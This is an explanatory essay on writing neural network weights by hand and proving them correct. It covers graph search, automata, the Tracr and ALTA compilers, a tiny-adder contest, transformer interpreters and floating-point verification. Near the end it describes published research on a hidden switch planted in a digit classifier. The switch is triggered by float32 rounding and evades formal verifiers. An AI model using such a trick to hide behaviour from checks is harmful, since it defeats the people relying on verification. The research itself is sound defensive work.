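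*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a network that performs one round of the shortest-path search with only five parameters, three weights of 1 and two biases of 0. For each point, the network adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the edge between them, and the smallest sum becomes the point's new distance. Each point also counts as its own neighbour, joined by an edge of length zero, so it can keep its current distance. For points the search has not reached, the network replaces the infinite distance with a number larger than the sum of all edge lengths.

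More than one set of weights computes the rule. Doubling both weights before the minimum and using a weight of ½ after it gives the same answers, so a builder can choose the weights that are easiest to read.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the stand-in for infinity by storing how close a point is instead of how far away. The closeness c is 4,096 minus the distance, or 0 if the search has not reached the point. At the start, c is 4,096 at the source and 0 everywhere else. The message from a neighbour is its own closeness minus the edge length, and m is the largest message that arrives. The update is

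new c = max(c, m) = relu(c) + relu(m − c)

The second form is the earlier formula for a maximum, because c is never negative, so relu(c) equals c. At the end, the network returns 4,096 − c.

Suppose the source S has edges of length 4 to point X and length 1 to point Y, Y has an edge of length 2 to X, and X has an edge of length 5 to point Z. The closeness values develop as follows:

| Round | S | X | Y | Z |
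|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,092 | 4,095 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4,093 | 4,095 | 4,087 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 4,093 | 4,095 | 4,088 |

In the second round the network finds the shorter path to X through Y, and in the third it shortens the distance to Z accordingly. The network returns distances of 0, 3, 1 and 8. It has 11 non-zero parameters, whatever the graph. In this encoding c cannot fall below 0, so a point more than 4,096 away looks the same as one that the search has not reached.

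On a grid where every move has length 1, the network can count rounds instead of storing distances. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' maze network, each open cell has a flag, which becomes 1 if the cell is the goal or a neighbouring cell's flag is 1. Two ReLU units clip the flag to the range from 0 to 1, so several flagged neighbours have the same effect as one. If a cell is three moves from the goal, its flag is 0 for three rounds and 1 after that. The network returns the number of rounds in which the flag was 0, which is the cell's distance from the goal.

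Both designs rely on operations that the architecture has to provide. Saldyt and Kambhampati wrote Bellman–Ford into graph attention networks, in which each point takes a weighted average of its neighbours' values. In the standard version, edge lengths affect the averaging weights but not the values, so the network has no natural way to add up the length of a path. They added two linear layers that carry edge lengths into the values, and a bias that makes it easier to leave inactive points unchanged.

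### A finite automaton that keeps its state

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed list of states. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. The Luhn rule can take this form if the network reads the card number from the right. The state only has to record the remainder when the total so far is divided by 10 and whether to double the next digit, so 20 states are enough for numbers of any length. The comb, by contrast, needs more teeth as the number gets longer.

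In a recurrent network, the natural encoding has one unit per state, with value 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) uses units that can multiply a state by an input, so the transition table becomes the weights. The weight for unit i, state j and symbol k is 1 if state j and symbol k lead to state i, and 0 otherwise. Unit i adds up the product of weight, state and symbol over all combinations of state and symbol. Only the current state and symbol have the value 1, so exactly one product across all units is 1, and it belongs to the unit for the next state.

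An ordinary recurrent network only adds its inputs, and it needs a hidden unit for each combination of state and symbol:

relu(state j + symbol k − 1)

This is 1 if the automaton was in state j and reads symbol k, and 0 otherwise. At the next step, the network obtains each state by adding the units whose table entries lead to it. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) describes a network of this kind with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Its hidden values form a separate cluster for each pair of state and symbol, so both the transition the automaton took and the state it reached can be read from them. With ReLU, if all values are exactly 0 or 1 at one step, they are exactly 0 or 1 at the next, so they stay exact for strings of any length.

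Automata that need little memory can be even smaller. To track whether the current position in a DNA sequence is inside a gene, a network can add 1 at a start codon (the three letters that begin a gene), subtract 1 at a stop codon, and again use two ReLU units to limit the result to 0 or 1. The two units take only three pairs of values: (0, 0) outside a gene, (1, 0) inside, and (2, 1) when a start codon appears inside a gene. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' gene finder also has three reachable states.

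Exactness is harder to preserve with a smooth activation function because it never quite outputs 0 or 1. Small errors at each symbol might add up until the states became indistinguishable. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that large enough weights prevent this.

In the simplest case, only one state leads to unit i on the current symbol, and that state has the value z. The new value is

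1 / (1 + e^(−H(z − ½)))

where H is the strength of the weights. With H = 10, a value of 1 becomes 0.9933 after one symbol and then settles at about 0.9928. A value of 0 settles at about 0.0072. Both are stable fixed points, meaning that the formula returns them unchanged and pulls nearby values towards them. There is a third fixed point at ½, but it is unstable, and values on either side of it move away. A million more symbols make no difference, because each step corrects the error left by the one before.

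This works only if the weights are large enough. The curve's slope at ½ is H/4, so the two stable points exist only if H is greater than 4. With H = 3, values that start at 1 and 0 reach about 0.52 and 0.48 after ten symbols, and they continue to converge.

When several states lead to the same unit, their small errors add up. Suppose every value that should be 0 is at most ε, and every value that should be 1 is at least 1 − ε. If r states lead to a unit that should now be 0, its new value is at most

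1 / (1 + e^(H(½ − rε)))

If this is no larger than ε, the same bounds hold after the next symbol, and so after every symbol. A unit that should be 1 also stays within its bound, because additional inputs only raise its value. The condition holds for up to four such states with H = 10 and ε = 0.01, and for more than 390 with H = 20 and ε = 0.0001.

Omlin and Giles's worst-case analysis likewise requires stronger weights for larger automata. Yet when they encoded random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states, the strength they needed was almost constant. They explained that random automata are average cases, and found extreme automata for which the strength does grow. Random automata probably avoid this growth because r in the formula stays small. Whatever the automaton's size, each state has on average only one state leading to it on a given symbol.

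The pull towards fixed points also limits what the network can remember. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) points out that small variations in the input to such a unit barely change its output, and that information can become confined to the stable points. This removes errors, but it also removes anything else stored in small differences between values, such as a running count. To keep a count, the network needs a unit that does not saturate, such as a ReLU.

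### Habits that make the network easy to check

Using whole-number weights is the most useful habit. They keep every sum a whole number, which float32 computes without rounding as long as the values stay within 2²⁴. The builder should also avoid large constants that later cancel. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' income-tax network, a bias of −30 switches off the units for the wrong filing status, and an input of +30 cancels it for the right one. Without rounding, the network would be within about two cents of the true tax, but the guaranteed bound in float32 is $1.90, and these two constants account for most of the increase.

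A network is also easier to check when few of its units vary independently. The 147 hidden units in the Luhn network all depend on the single number S, so they have only 145 possible combinations of values. In a network with many unrelated active units, each additional one can double the number of combinations.

Each unit should have one meaning that the builder can state in a sentence, because a reader can then check the units one at a time. Merging layers can destroy these meanings. In the divisor network, new A and new B are plain weighted sums, so a builder could substitute them into the next step and pass p, q and r on directly:

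new p = relu(p + 2q − r), new q = relu(r − p − 2q), new r = relu(r − q)

This computes the same values with fewer operations, but A and B no longer appear, and the weight 2 doesn't correspond to anything in the rule.

Constants should be calculated from the specification, preferably in the same program that writes the weights. The language model that wrote Bhattacharjee and colleagues' day-of-week network set its one free constant from memory, to 4 instead of 5. The rest of the construction was correct, but every date came out one day off.

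## Writing the weights of a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as letters or digits, and keeps a list of numbers at each position. These lists make up the residual stream. Each layer reads them and adds its output to them, so later layers can still use what earlier ones stored. Attention layers, which copy or average information between positions, alternate with feedforward layers, which apply ReLU units at each position separately. Writing a transformer by hand therefore requires dividing a procedure into steps that move information between positions and steps that compute within a position.

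### RASP and its two operations for attention

RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has separate operations for these two kinds of step. Every variable holds one value per position of the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Elementwise operations, such as multiplying every index by 3, correspond to feedforward layers.

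RASP represents attention with two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares two variables and returns a table of zeros and ones that marks which positions each position reads from. `aggregate` averages a variable over those positions. Suppose three positions hold 10, 20 and 30. If the first position reads only from itself, the second reads from nothing and the third reads from the first two, `aggregate` returns 10, 0 and 15. Unlike real attention, which can weight its sources unequally, a RASP selection either includes a position or leaves it out.

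This program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1. The second makes each position read from itself and every earlier position, and the third averages the marks at those positions.

### Tracr's six steps

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it mainly to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings are known. It compiles the program above in six steps:

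1. The compiler draws a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on the tokens, while `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the indices.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. `is_x` can be 0 or 1. If the input has at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation on its own. `is_x` becomes a small feedforward block that looks up the token, and `select` and `aggregate` together become one attention head (a unit of attention with its own weights).
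4. It assigns these blocks to layers. Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer, but the attention head needs `is_x` first. The first attention layer therefore does nothing, and the head goes into the second.
5. It reserves separate places in the residual stream for every variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices, merging blocks that share a layer.

The attention head's weights come directly from the program. Each position has a one-hot code for its index, so a matrix can hold the whole `prevs` table. The entry for reading position i and source position j is 1 if j ≤ i and 0 otherwise. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before applying softmax.

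Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to some token even when a position selects none. Tracr therefore adds a token at the start of every input and, in a head like this one, gives it a score of 50. This start token receives almost all the weight when a position selects no tokens and almost none otherwise. On the input "x a c x", the scores at the letter "a" are 50 for the start token, 100 for the first "x" and "a", and 0 for the last two letters. The first two letters get half the weight each and the start token gets about 10⁻²², so the average of `is_x` is 1/2.

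The residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, namely the token, its index and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and they change as follows on "x a c x":

| After | `is_x` at x, a, c, x | `frac_prevs` at x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 1 (idle) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feedforward 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
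| Attention 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Feedforward 2 (idle) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

### Where Tracr is not exact

In this example the softmax leak is far too small to affect a float32 result, although float32 still has to round 1/3. Arithmetic on numerical variables is a more serious source of error. Tracr uses lookup tables for categories, such as letters, but approximates functions of numbers with piecewise linear functions. One layer sorts the input into narrow ranges, and the next returns one output value per range. The compiler places the ranges around the values it listed in the second step, which keeps the error small for those values.

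Counting, for example, can limit the length of the input. To sort numbers without duplicates, a program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one to find its place in the sorted order. Attention can only average, so Tracr puts a 1 at the start token and a 0 everywhere else. If a position selects the start token and w others, the average is 1/(1 + w), and a feedforward layer has to recover w from it. For counts of 3 and 4, the averages are 0.25 and 0.2, which are easy to tell apart. For 100 and 101, they differ by less than 0.0001, so the layer needs much finer ranges and more accurate inputs.

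Tracr also leaves out part of RASP. A RASP program can combine two selections with "or", but a single attention head generally can't. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 to positions that meet both conditions and 1 to those that meet only one. When the scores are then multiplied by 100, the positions with 2 take practically all the weight. The programmer can avoid the problem by first combining the variables into pairs, but this requires a one-hot code for every possible pair.

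### Loops and inputs of any length

Each layer of a Tracr network performs its part of the program once, so the number of steps is fixed. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler for programs with loops. Every layer of the compiled network has the same weights, so each additional layer runs the loop once more. A program can name a variable that signals when to stop.

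Their program for parity, which determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, keeps two variables at each position. `parity` starts as the bit, and `done` starts as 0. A start token before the first bit has `parity` 0 and `done` 1. In each layer, a position that is not done reads its left neighbour's variables. If the neighbour is done, the position adds the neighbour's parity to its own, with 1 + 1 giving 0, and becomes done.

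On the bits 1, 0, 1, the first position finishes in the first layer with parity 1. The second finishes in the second layer, also with parity 1, and the third finishes in the third layer with 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. This is correct because the string has two 1s.

ALTA writes the feedforward layer as a list of if-then rules, with one hidden unit per rule. One rule changes parity from 0 to 1 when the position is not done, its neighbour is done and the neighbour's parity is 1. With one-hot codes, its unit is

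relu([parity = 0] + [done = 0] + [left done = 1] + [left parity = 1] − 3)

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The unit's output weights add 1 to the place for "parity = 1" and subtract 1 from the place for "parity = 0". The whole program needs seven rules, four of which only clear the values that attention fetched, to make room for the next ones. None of the rules mentions an absolute position, so the same weights work for strings of any length, using one layer per bit.

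Addition works similarly. The program keeps pointers to the current digit of each number and to the place for the next digit of the answer. In each pass, it adds the two digits and the carry, writes the result, and moves all the pointers one place to the left. For 34 + 56, it writes 0 and carries 1, then writes 9. The compiled network has 884 rules and six attention heads, and needs N + 2 layers for numbers of N digits. Shaw and colleagues tested it on pairs of numbers with up to 50 digits and found no errors.

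Writing rules separately also avoids a full lookup table, because each rule includes only the variables it depends on. Their program for SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

The compiled transformer's attention still uses softmax, with scores multiplied by 100, so Shaw and colleagues claim only that it matches the program up to numerical approximation. They also found that transformers trained on examples of parity did not learn the seven-rule solution.

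### A contest for the smallest adder

A compiler produces readable weights, but it is not designed to produce the smallest network. In 2026, Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999. He had already asked two coding agents to train such a network. Claude Code returned one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex returned one with 1,644.

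The network must contain attention and write its answer one token at a time, feeding each digit back in as input. The code around it must be general enough to run a different task with different weights, so that code must not line up digits or pass carries. Entrants may choose any fixed way of writing the numbers, including reversed digits, as long as it does not encode the answer. The contest counts a parameter once even if several parts of the network use it, and does not count fixed encodings of position.

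In mid-April 2026, the record was 10 parameters for networks with hand-written weights and 62 for trained networks. Both networks scored 100%. The smaller one has a single layer and keeps two numbers at each position.

Litzenberger's hand-written network has 36 parameters and a design that is easier to follow. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, this count excludes zeros and identity matrices, which only copy values. Counting every non-zero entry gives 95. The published code, *TinyAdder*, includes a nine-parameter version that is "pushing the rules", according to its own description. These totals therefore depend heavily on how often a design can reuse the same number, and are a poor guide to how hard the design is to understand.

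### One sum with a long carry

Litzenberger's network takes both numbers with leading zeros, so that each has ten digits, and writes an answer of eleven digits from left to right. Consider

4999999997 + 0000000005 = 05000000002

In school addition, the carry from the last column passes through eight nines before it turns the 4 into a 5. The network has to write that 5 near the beginning, so it must work out the effect of the carry before writing any of the lower digits.

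It avoids carrying altogether by keeping a remainder, which is the sum of the two inputs minus the value of the digits already written. The next digit is the number of times the current place value fits into the remainder:

| Digit of the answer | Place value | Remainder | Remainder ÷ place value | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,000,000,000 | 5,000,000,002 | 0.5000000002 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1,000,000,000 | 5,000,000,002 | 5.000000002 | 5 |
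| 3rd to 10th | 100,000,000 down to 10 | 2 | 0.00000002 up to 0.2 | 0 each time |
| 11th | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To compute the remainder, the network first needs a power of ten for every digit. An attention head produces these using ALiBi, a standard technique that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The slope is the natural logarithm of 10, so a token's weight falls tenfold with each position of distance. The head attends to the start token, the plus sign and the equals sign. Its output falls tenfold from one digit to the next and resets at each of these markers. With zero-padding, the markers are always eleven positions apart, so fixed constants can bring the two inputs and the answer to the same scale. The equals sign's contribution is negative, so the answer's digits count as negative.

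Ordinary softmax would spoil this pattern, because its weights must add up to 1. The network uses a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator:

e^(sⱼ) / (1 + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_T))

A bias of −30 makes the exponentials tiny compared with that 1, so each weight is almost exactly e^(sⱼ) and falls tenfold per position as required.

A feedforward layer with gated units, which can multiply two numbers, then multiplies each digit by its power of ten. The second attention layer averages these products over the N tokens so far plus one extra item, so it returns their total divided by N + 1. Another head in the first layer supplies 1/(N + 1), and the network scales the candidate digits by this factor too, so the division does not affect their comparison with the total.

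The last layer gives each candidate digit d the score

−|remainder − (d + ½) × place value|

and the highest score wins. Adding ½ aims at the middle of the range in which d is the right digit. For the second digit of the answer, candidate 5 misses by 499,999,998 and candidate 4 by 500,000,002, so the network writes 5. The margin is only 4.

This is why the network needs 64-bit numbers, known as doubles. Near five billion, float32 can store only multiples of 512. The sums 5,000,000,002 and 4,999,999,999 would both round to 5,000,000,000, although only one has the long carry. Doubles have about 16 significant decimal digits, enough to separate them.

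The formula can produce ties between candidate digits. For the last digit, the remainder is exactly 2, which is equally far from 1.5 and 2.5, so candidates 1 and 2 tie. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* notes that the last position has to be rounded up. The same tie can arise earlier, whenever all the remaining digits are zeros. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, for example, candidates 0 and 1 tie for the first digit. A builder could prevent all these ties by adding ½ to the remainder, which is otherwise a whole number, so that it never falls on a boundary between candidates.

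### What the contest score leaves unproved

To qualify, a network must correctly add at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs of numbers. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, so even a perfect score on the sample is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with errors on about 3 × 10¹⁶ of them.

Random pairs are also a weak test of carrying. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add to 9, which happens one time in ten. About one random pair in 44,000 has a carry that passes through five or more columns. A network could fail on every such pair and still have about an 80% chance of a perfect score on the random sample. The contest's checking program also tests ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries, but these cover only a few of the pairs with long carries.

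A proof for all pairs would have to cover both the procedure and the arithmetic. The procedure is the easier part. If all the digits written so far are correct, the remainder is less than ten times the current place value. The next digit is therefore between 0 and 9, and the rule in the table finds it as long as ties go to the larger candidate. Repeating this argument at each position covers all eleven digits.

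For the arithmetic, the proof must show that errors never change which candidate the network selects. If the builder has added ½ to the remainder, the computed comparison can be off by almost half a unit before a digit changes. The largest sum is 19,999,999,998, so the allowed error is about 2.5 parts in 10¹¹. Double-precision rounding introduces an error of about one part in 10¹⁶, and the bias of −30 leaves the powers of ten wrong by about one part in 10¹³. Both errors seem well below this limit, but a proof would still have to track them through every operation, in the order the machine performs them.

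ALTA's adder needs a different proof. Each step depends on two digits and a carry, so all 200 combinations can be checked. The rest of the proof would show that the pointers always reach the right digits and that the small weight softmax gives to other positions never changes the result.

### Machines that take the program as input

Each network so far has one rule written into its weights, so a new rule needs new weights. Another approach is to write an interpreter into the weights once and supply each program as input. Giannou and colleagues did this in 2023 for a machine with a single instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to another line of the program if the result is zero or less. With unlimited memory, repeating this instruction is enough to carry out any algorithm.

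Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level language that C programs can be compiled to. The transformer has seven layers and 36 numbers at each position. The post mentions compilation machinery that generated the weights, but it also says in one place that the model "learns" the interpreter.

The transformer receives the program as tokens. A program that adds 3 and 5 has instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. The transformer then writes a record of the run, using at most five tokens per instruction. In this example, it records 3, then 5, then 8, then the output and a stop signal. It can't change tokens it has already written, so it reconstructs the machine's memory from the record.

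To look up address i, it has to find an entry labelled i among all the earlier ones. An entry with label j has the key (2j, −j²), the lookup uses the query (i, 1), and the attention score is the sum of their products:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

This score is largest when j = i, and the nearest wrong label scores 1 less, which is enough for hard attention in exact arithmetic. In float32, though, scores exceed 2²⁴ once addresses pass 4,096, and rounding can erase that difference. Anyone using this method has to check that the number format is precise enough for the largest address. If the program writes to an address more than once, the score also needs a small extra term to break the tie in favour of the latest entry.

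Keys with only two numbers are also fast to search, because they are points in a plane and the best match for any query lies on the outer boundary of these points. The system maintains that boundary, so it can find each entry in time proportional to the logarithm of the record's length. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. He also argues that if a compiled Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is correct too. That follows only if the interpreter is exact for every instruction the solver uses and for a record as long as the one the solver produces.

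*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) stores the machine's whole state in a fixed-size matrix with 155 rows and 1,024 columns. In the standard version, 32 columns are working space, 64 hold data and 928 hold the program's instructions. One pass through eight layers executes one instruction, and the output matrix becomes the next input. The machine has 22 kinds of instruction, and a compiler translates a subset of C into them.

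A single subtraction layer serves all 22. To add c to b, the earlier layers prepare b − (−c), and to copy c they prepare c − 0. Subtraction normally passes a borrow from column to column, but Loom computes every bit of the result at once. For the bit with place value P, let D be the difference between the two numbers when only that bit and the lower ones are kept. D lies between −(2P − 1) and 2P − 1, and the bit of the result is

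[D ≥ −P] + [D ≤ −1] + [D ≥ P] − 1

Since D is a whole number, two ReLU units can compute each bracket, as in the earlier step functions for whole-number inputs. For example, 5 − 3 is 010 in binary. For the middle bit, P is 2. The last two bits of 5 and 3 represent 1 and 3, so D is −2 and the formula gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. For the last bit, P is 1 and D is 0, so the formula gives 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0.

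Turkcan proved this formula for numbers of any fixed bit width and also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The evidence for the machine as a whole is weaker, consisting of 111 passed tests with runs of up to 1,000 instructions. Loom stores bits as −1 and 1, but softmax attention returns them with small errors, which two of the layers correct. The last layer resets any stored value within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to that number. A proof for programs of any length would have to show that no step produces an error larger than 0.1. One instruction, which finds the position of a given value in memory, works only if the value occurs once. If the value occurs twice, the instruction returns an average of the two positions.

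The designs differ in what the weights contain:

| Network | Fixed in the weights | Supplied as input | Where the working memory is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr and ALTA networks | One program | The sequence to process | Residual stream |
| AdderBoard networks | Addition | Two numbers | Residual stream and the digits written so far |
| WebAssembly interpreter | The instruction set | A program and its data, as tokens | A record that grows with every step |
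| Loom | 22 kinds of instruction | A program and its data, as columns of a matrix | The same matrix, which never grows |

Someone who understood every weight in the two interpreters would know how they execute instructions, but would still have to read the program to find out which rule it computes.

Running a program through an interpreter can also be slow. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compares two ways of running a small story-writing model inside a larger language model. On a processor that other developers had compiled into layers added to the larger model, each character of a story takes about 25,000 tokens. Chawla and Dhiman compiled a different small model directly into such layers, and it produces one character per token but predicts text less well. Direct compilation is usually better for a rule that won't change, and an interpreter is worth using when the same weights must run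 many programs.

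## Proving the network right on every input, in the machine's own arithmetic

Most of the arguments so far treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. A computer rounds every result that its number format can't represent exactly, so a proof about the formula does not establish what the program returns.

Float32 has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but only the even ones from there to 2²⁵. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two float32 numbers, and the usual rounding rule picks 2²⁴. A float32 unit that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order therefore returns 0. If it adds 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first, it returns the correct answer, 1. With 64-bit numbers it returns 1 in either order.

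The builder usually can't choose the order. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a page of notes for a widely used neural-network library, warns that results can differ between processors, between releases, and between processing an input alone and processing it in a batch.

### Proofs that rounding breaks

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in some region, for example that no small change to an image changes the network's answer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

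Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a hidden switch into a network that classifies handwritten digits. The switch computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and a result of 0 makes the network misclassify images. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected this kind of switch.

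A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still be wrong about a network that runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a verifier that computes with exact fractions and has itself been formally verified. On three ordinary trained networks, at the usual size of image change, he found no test image for which its verdict was false. He then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but cancelling the large numbers left rounding errors. The verifier still approved 9,549 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The ±30 in the written income-tax network causes the same kind of error on a much smaller scale.

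### The float-safety theorem

A written network can often avoid rounding altogether. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this, which they call float safety. Every float32 number is a whole number of steps of some power of two, such as quarters or sixteenths. If all the inputs to a layer are multiples of one such step and all its weights are multiples of another, every product is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. Take this as the layer's output step and write the biases in it too. For each unit, add up the sizes of all the terms, ignoring their signs:

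M = |w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ| + |b|, counted in output steps

If M is at most 2²⁴ for every unit on every input in the domain, the float32 network gives exactly the same result as the formula, whatever order the machine adds the terms in.

The proof is short. Each product is a whole number of steps no larger than M, and so is the sum of any selection of the terms. Float32 can hold all of these numbers exactly, so rounding doesn't change them. ReLU and the maximum add no rounding error either, so the next layer receives exact inputs and the same argument applies to it.

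For example, suppose a unit computes 1.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 2 before its ReLU, where both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. The output step is one quarter, and in quarters the sum is 6x₁ − x₂ + 8. M is therefore at most 6,000 + 1,000 + 8 = 7,008, far below the limit of 2²⁴. The guarantee holds for inputs up to 2,396,744, where M is exactly 2²⁴. Above that, many answers would still be right, but the theorem no longer applies.

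The condition has to ignore signs because a small result can come from large intermediate values. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but its M is 33,554,433.

In the Luhn network, the digits contribute at most 144 to a hidden unit and the largest bias has size 145, so M is at most 289 in the first layer. In the output layer M reaches 44,405, because the comb's units return large numbers that then cancel. The day-of-week network has the highest M of the fixed-size networks in the original set, 1,297,920. This is less than 8% of the limit, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues had expected the network's numbers to stay below 1,024.

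Running a network on all of its inputs on one computer normally shows only that the network is right for that computer's order of addition. If M stays within the limit, the theorem implies that the result holds for every order, so the exhaustive test is a proof.

The machine must carry out each multiplication and addition in float32 or a wider format and round the result to the nearest number in that format. It must also keep extremely small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Rounding can also change how an activation function behaves. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in float32 it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at x = 15.000003.

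### A bound for weights such as 0.01

The theorem is of little use for a weight like 0.01, which is not a binary fraction. The nearest float32 number is 5,368,709 steps of 2⁻²⁹, so four inputs of 1 with this weight push M past the limit. For networks with such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the error layer by layer.

One float32 rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size, as long as the number is not extremely small or large. For a sum of n terms, including the bias, the combined effect is at most γ = nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the terms' sizes, in any order of addition. Suppose a unit's inputs h are each off by at most ε. Its output is then off by at most

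|w|ε + γ(|w|(|h| + ε) + |b|)

where each product stands for a sum over all the inputs. The part before the plus sign is error carried over from the previous layer, and the rest is new rounding. If the exact output is further from a decision boundary than the final bound, the float32 network makes the same decision as the exact one.

In the Roman-numeral network, only the last layer introduces rounding error. It adds 33 terms, so γ is about two millionths, and for a numeral near 4,000 the output can be off by about 0.008. That is most of the proven bound on the total error, 0.0088. Rounding the output to the nearest whole number would correct an error about 57 times that bound.

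The tax network's error without rounding and the bound on its rounding error are both piecewise linear in income, so each is largest at a breakpoint or at an end of the range. Checking those points is enough to cover the whole continuous range of incomes. The resulting guarantee of $1.90 is cautious, because it allows for every rounding error being as large as possible and in the same direction. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the network in PyTorch at every whole dollar up to $2 million, it was never off by more than $0.18.

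A unit that is certain to be switched off returns exactly 0, so the bound can leave it out. Leaving out these units reduced the bounds for five other tax networks from as much as $19.70 to at most $2.63.

### Covering the domain with fewer checks

Once the arithmetic has been accounted for, the remaining obstacle is the number of inputs. The simplest proof is to check every input by program, but this may first require an argument that reduces how many must be checked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' routing network takes a 32-bit internet address and chooses one of eight ports by the longest listed prefix that matches. No prefix in the table is longer than 20 bits, and the weights from the last 12 bits are all zero, so neither the rule nor the network depends on those bits. Checking the 2²⁰ patterns of the first 20 bits, about a million, therefore covers all 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion.

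For the Luhn network, no group of inputs is irrelevant, and testing every card number at a million per second would take more than 300 years. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the problem in stages and merging cases that all later stages would treat the same. The checker goes through the digits in order. After each digit, it lists the distinct sets of values that the hidden units' sums can have, each with the Luhn rule's remainder so far. All the hidden units depend on the same running total, so the list has ten entries after one digit, for totals 0 to 9, then 19 after two digits and 145 after sixteen. For each of the final 145, the checker compares the network's answer with the rule's. It uses the actual weights, so if one of them made a hidden unit depend on something other than the running total, the list would grow but the check would still be correct.

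A Sudoku grid can be filled in 9⁸¹ ways, about 2 × 10⁷⁷, which is too many to test one by one. The certificate for a Sudoku checker therefore compares every weight with a template and then proves that the template is correct. The network has 243 hidden units, one for each digit in each row, column and box, and each unit returns 1 if its digit is missing there. Each row, column or box has nine cells, so if no digit is missing, none can appear twice.

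Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a solver called z3 to check the chess network, which decides whether the white king is in check. Such a solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. The researchers wrote the network's units and the rules of chess as conditions on which piece stands where, and asked for a board on which the two disagree. The solver proved, for each square the white king can stand on, that no such board exists. The result covers boards with exactly one white king, at most one piece per square, and the two kings not on neighbouring squares.

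The checker can cover sequences of any length by tracking a network's states instead of testing each input. Starting from the gene finder's initial state, it applied all 64 three-letter codons to each state it reached. It found only three states, so 192 transitions cover every sequence. It also checked the network's output on each transition.

### Every graph at once

The argument for the shortest-path network can't depend on the size of the graph. In each round, every point should replace its closeness c with the larger of c and m, the largest message from a neighbour. With edge lengths from 1 to 5, c is always between 0 and 4,096 and m between −5 and 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the update on all 16.8 million pairs of whole numbers in these ranges.

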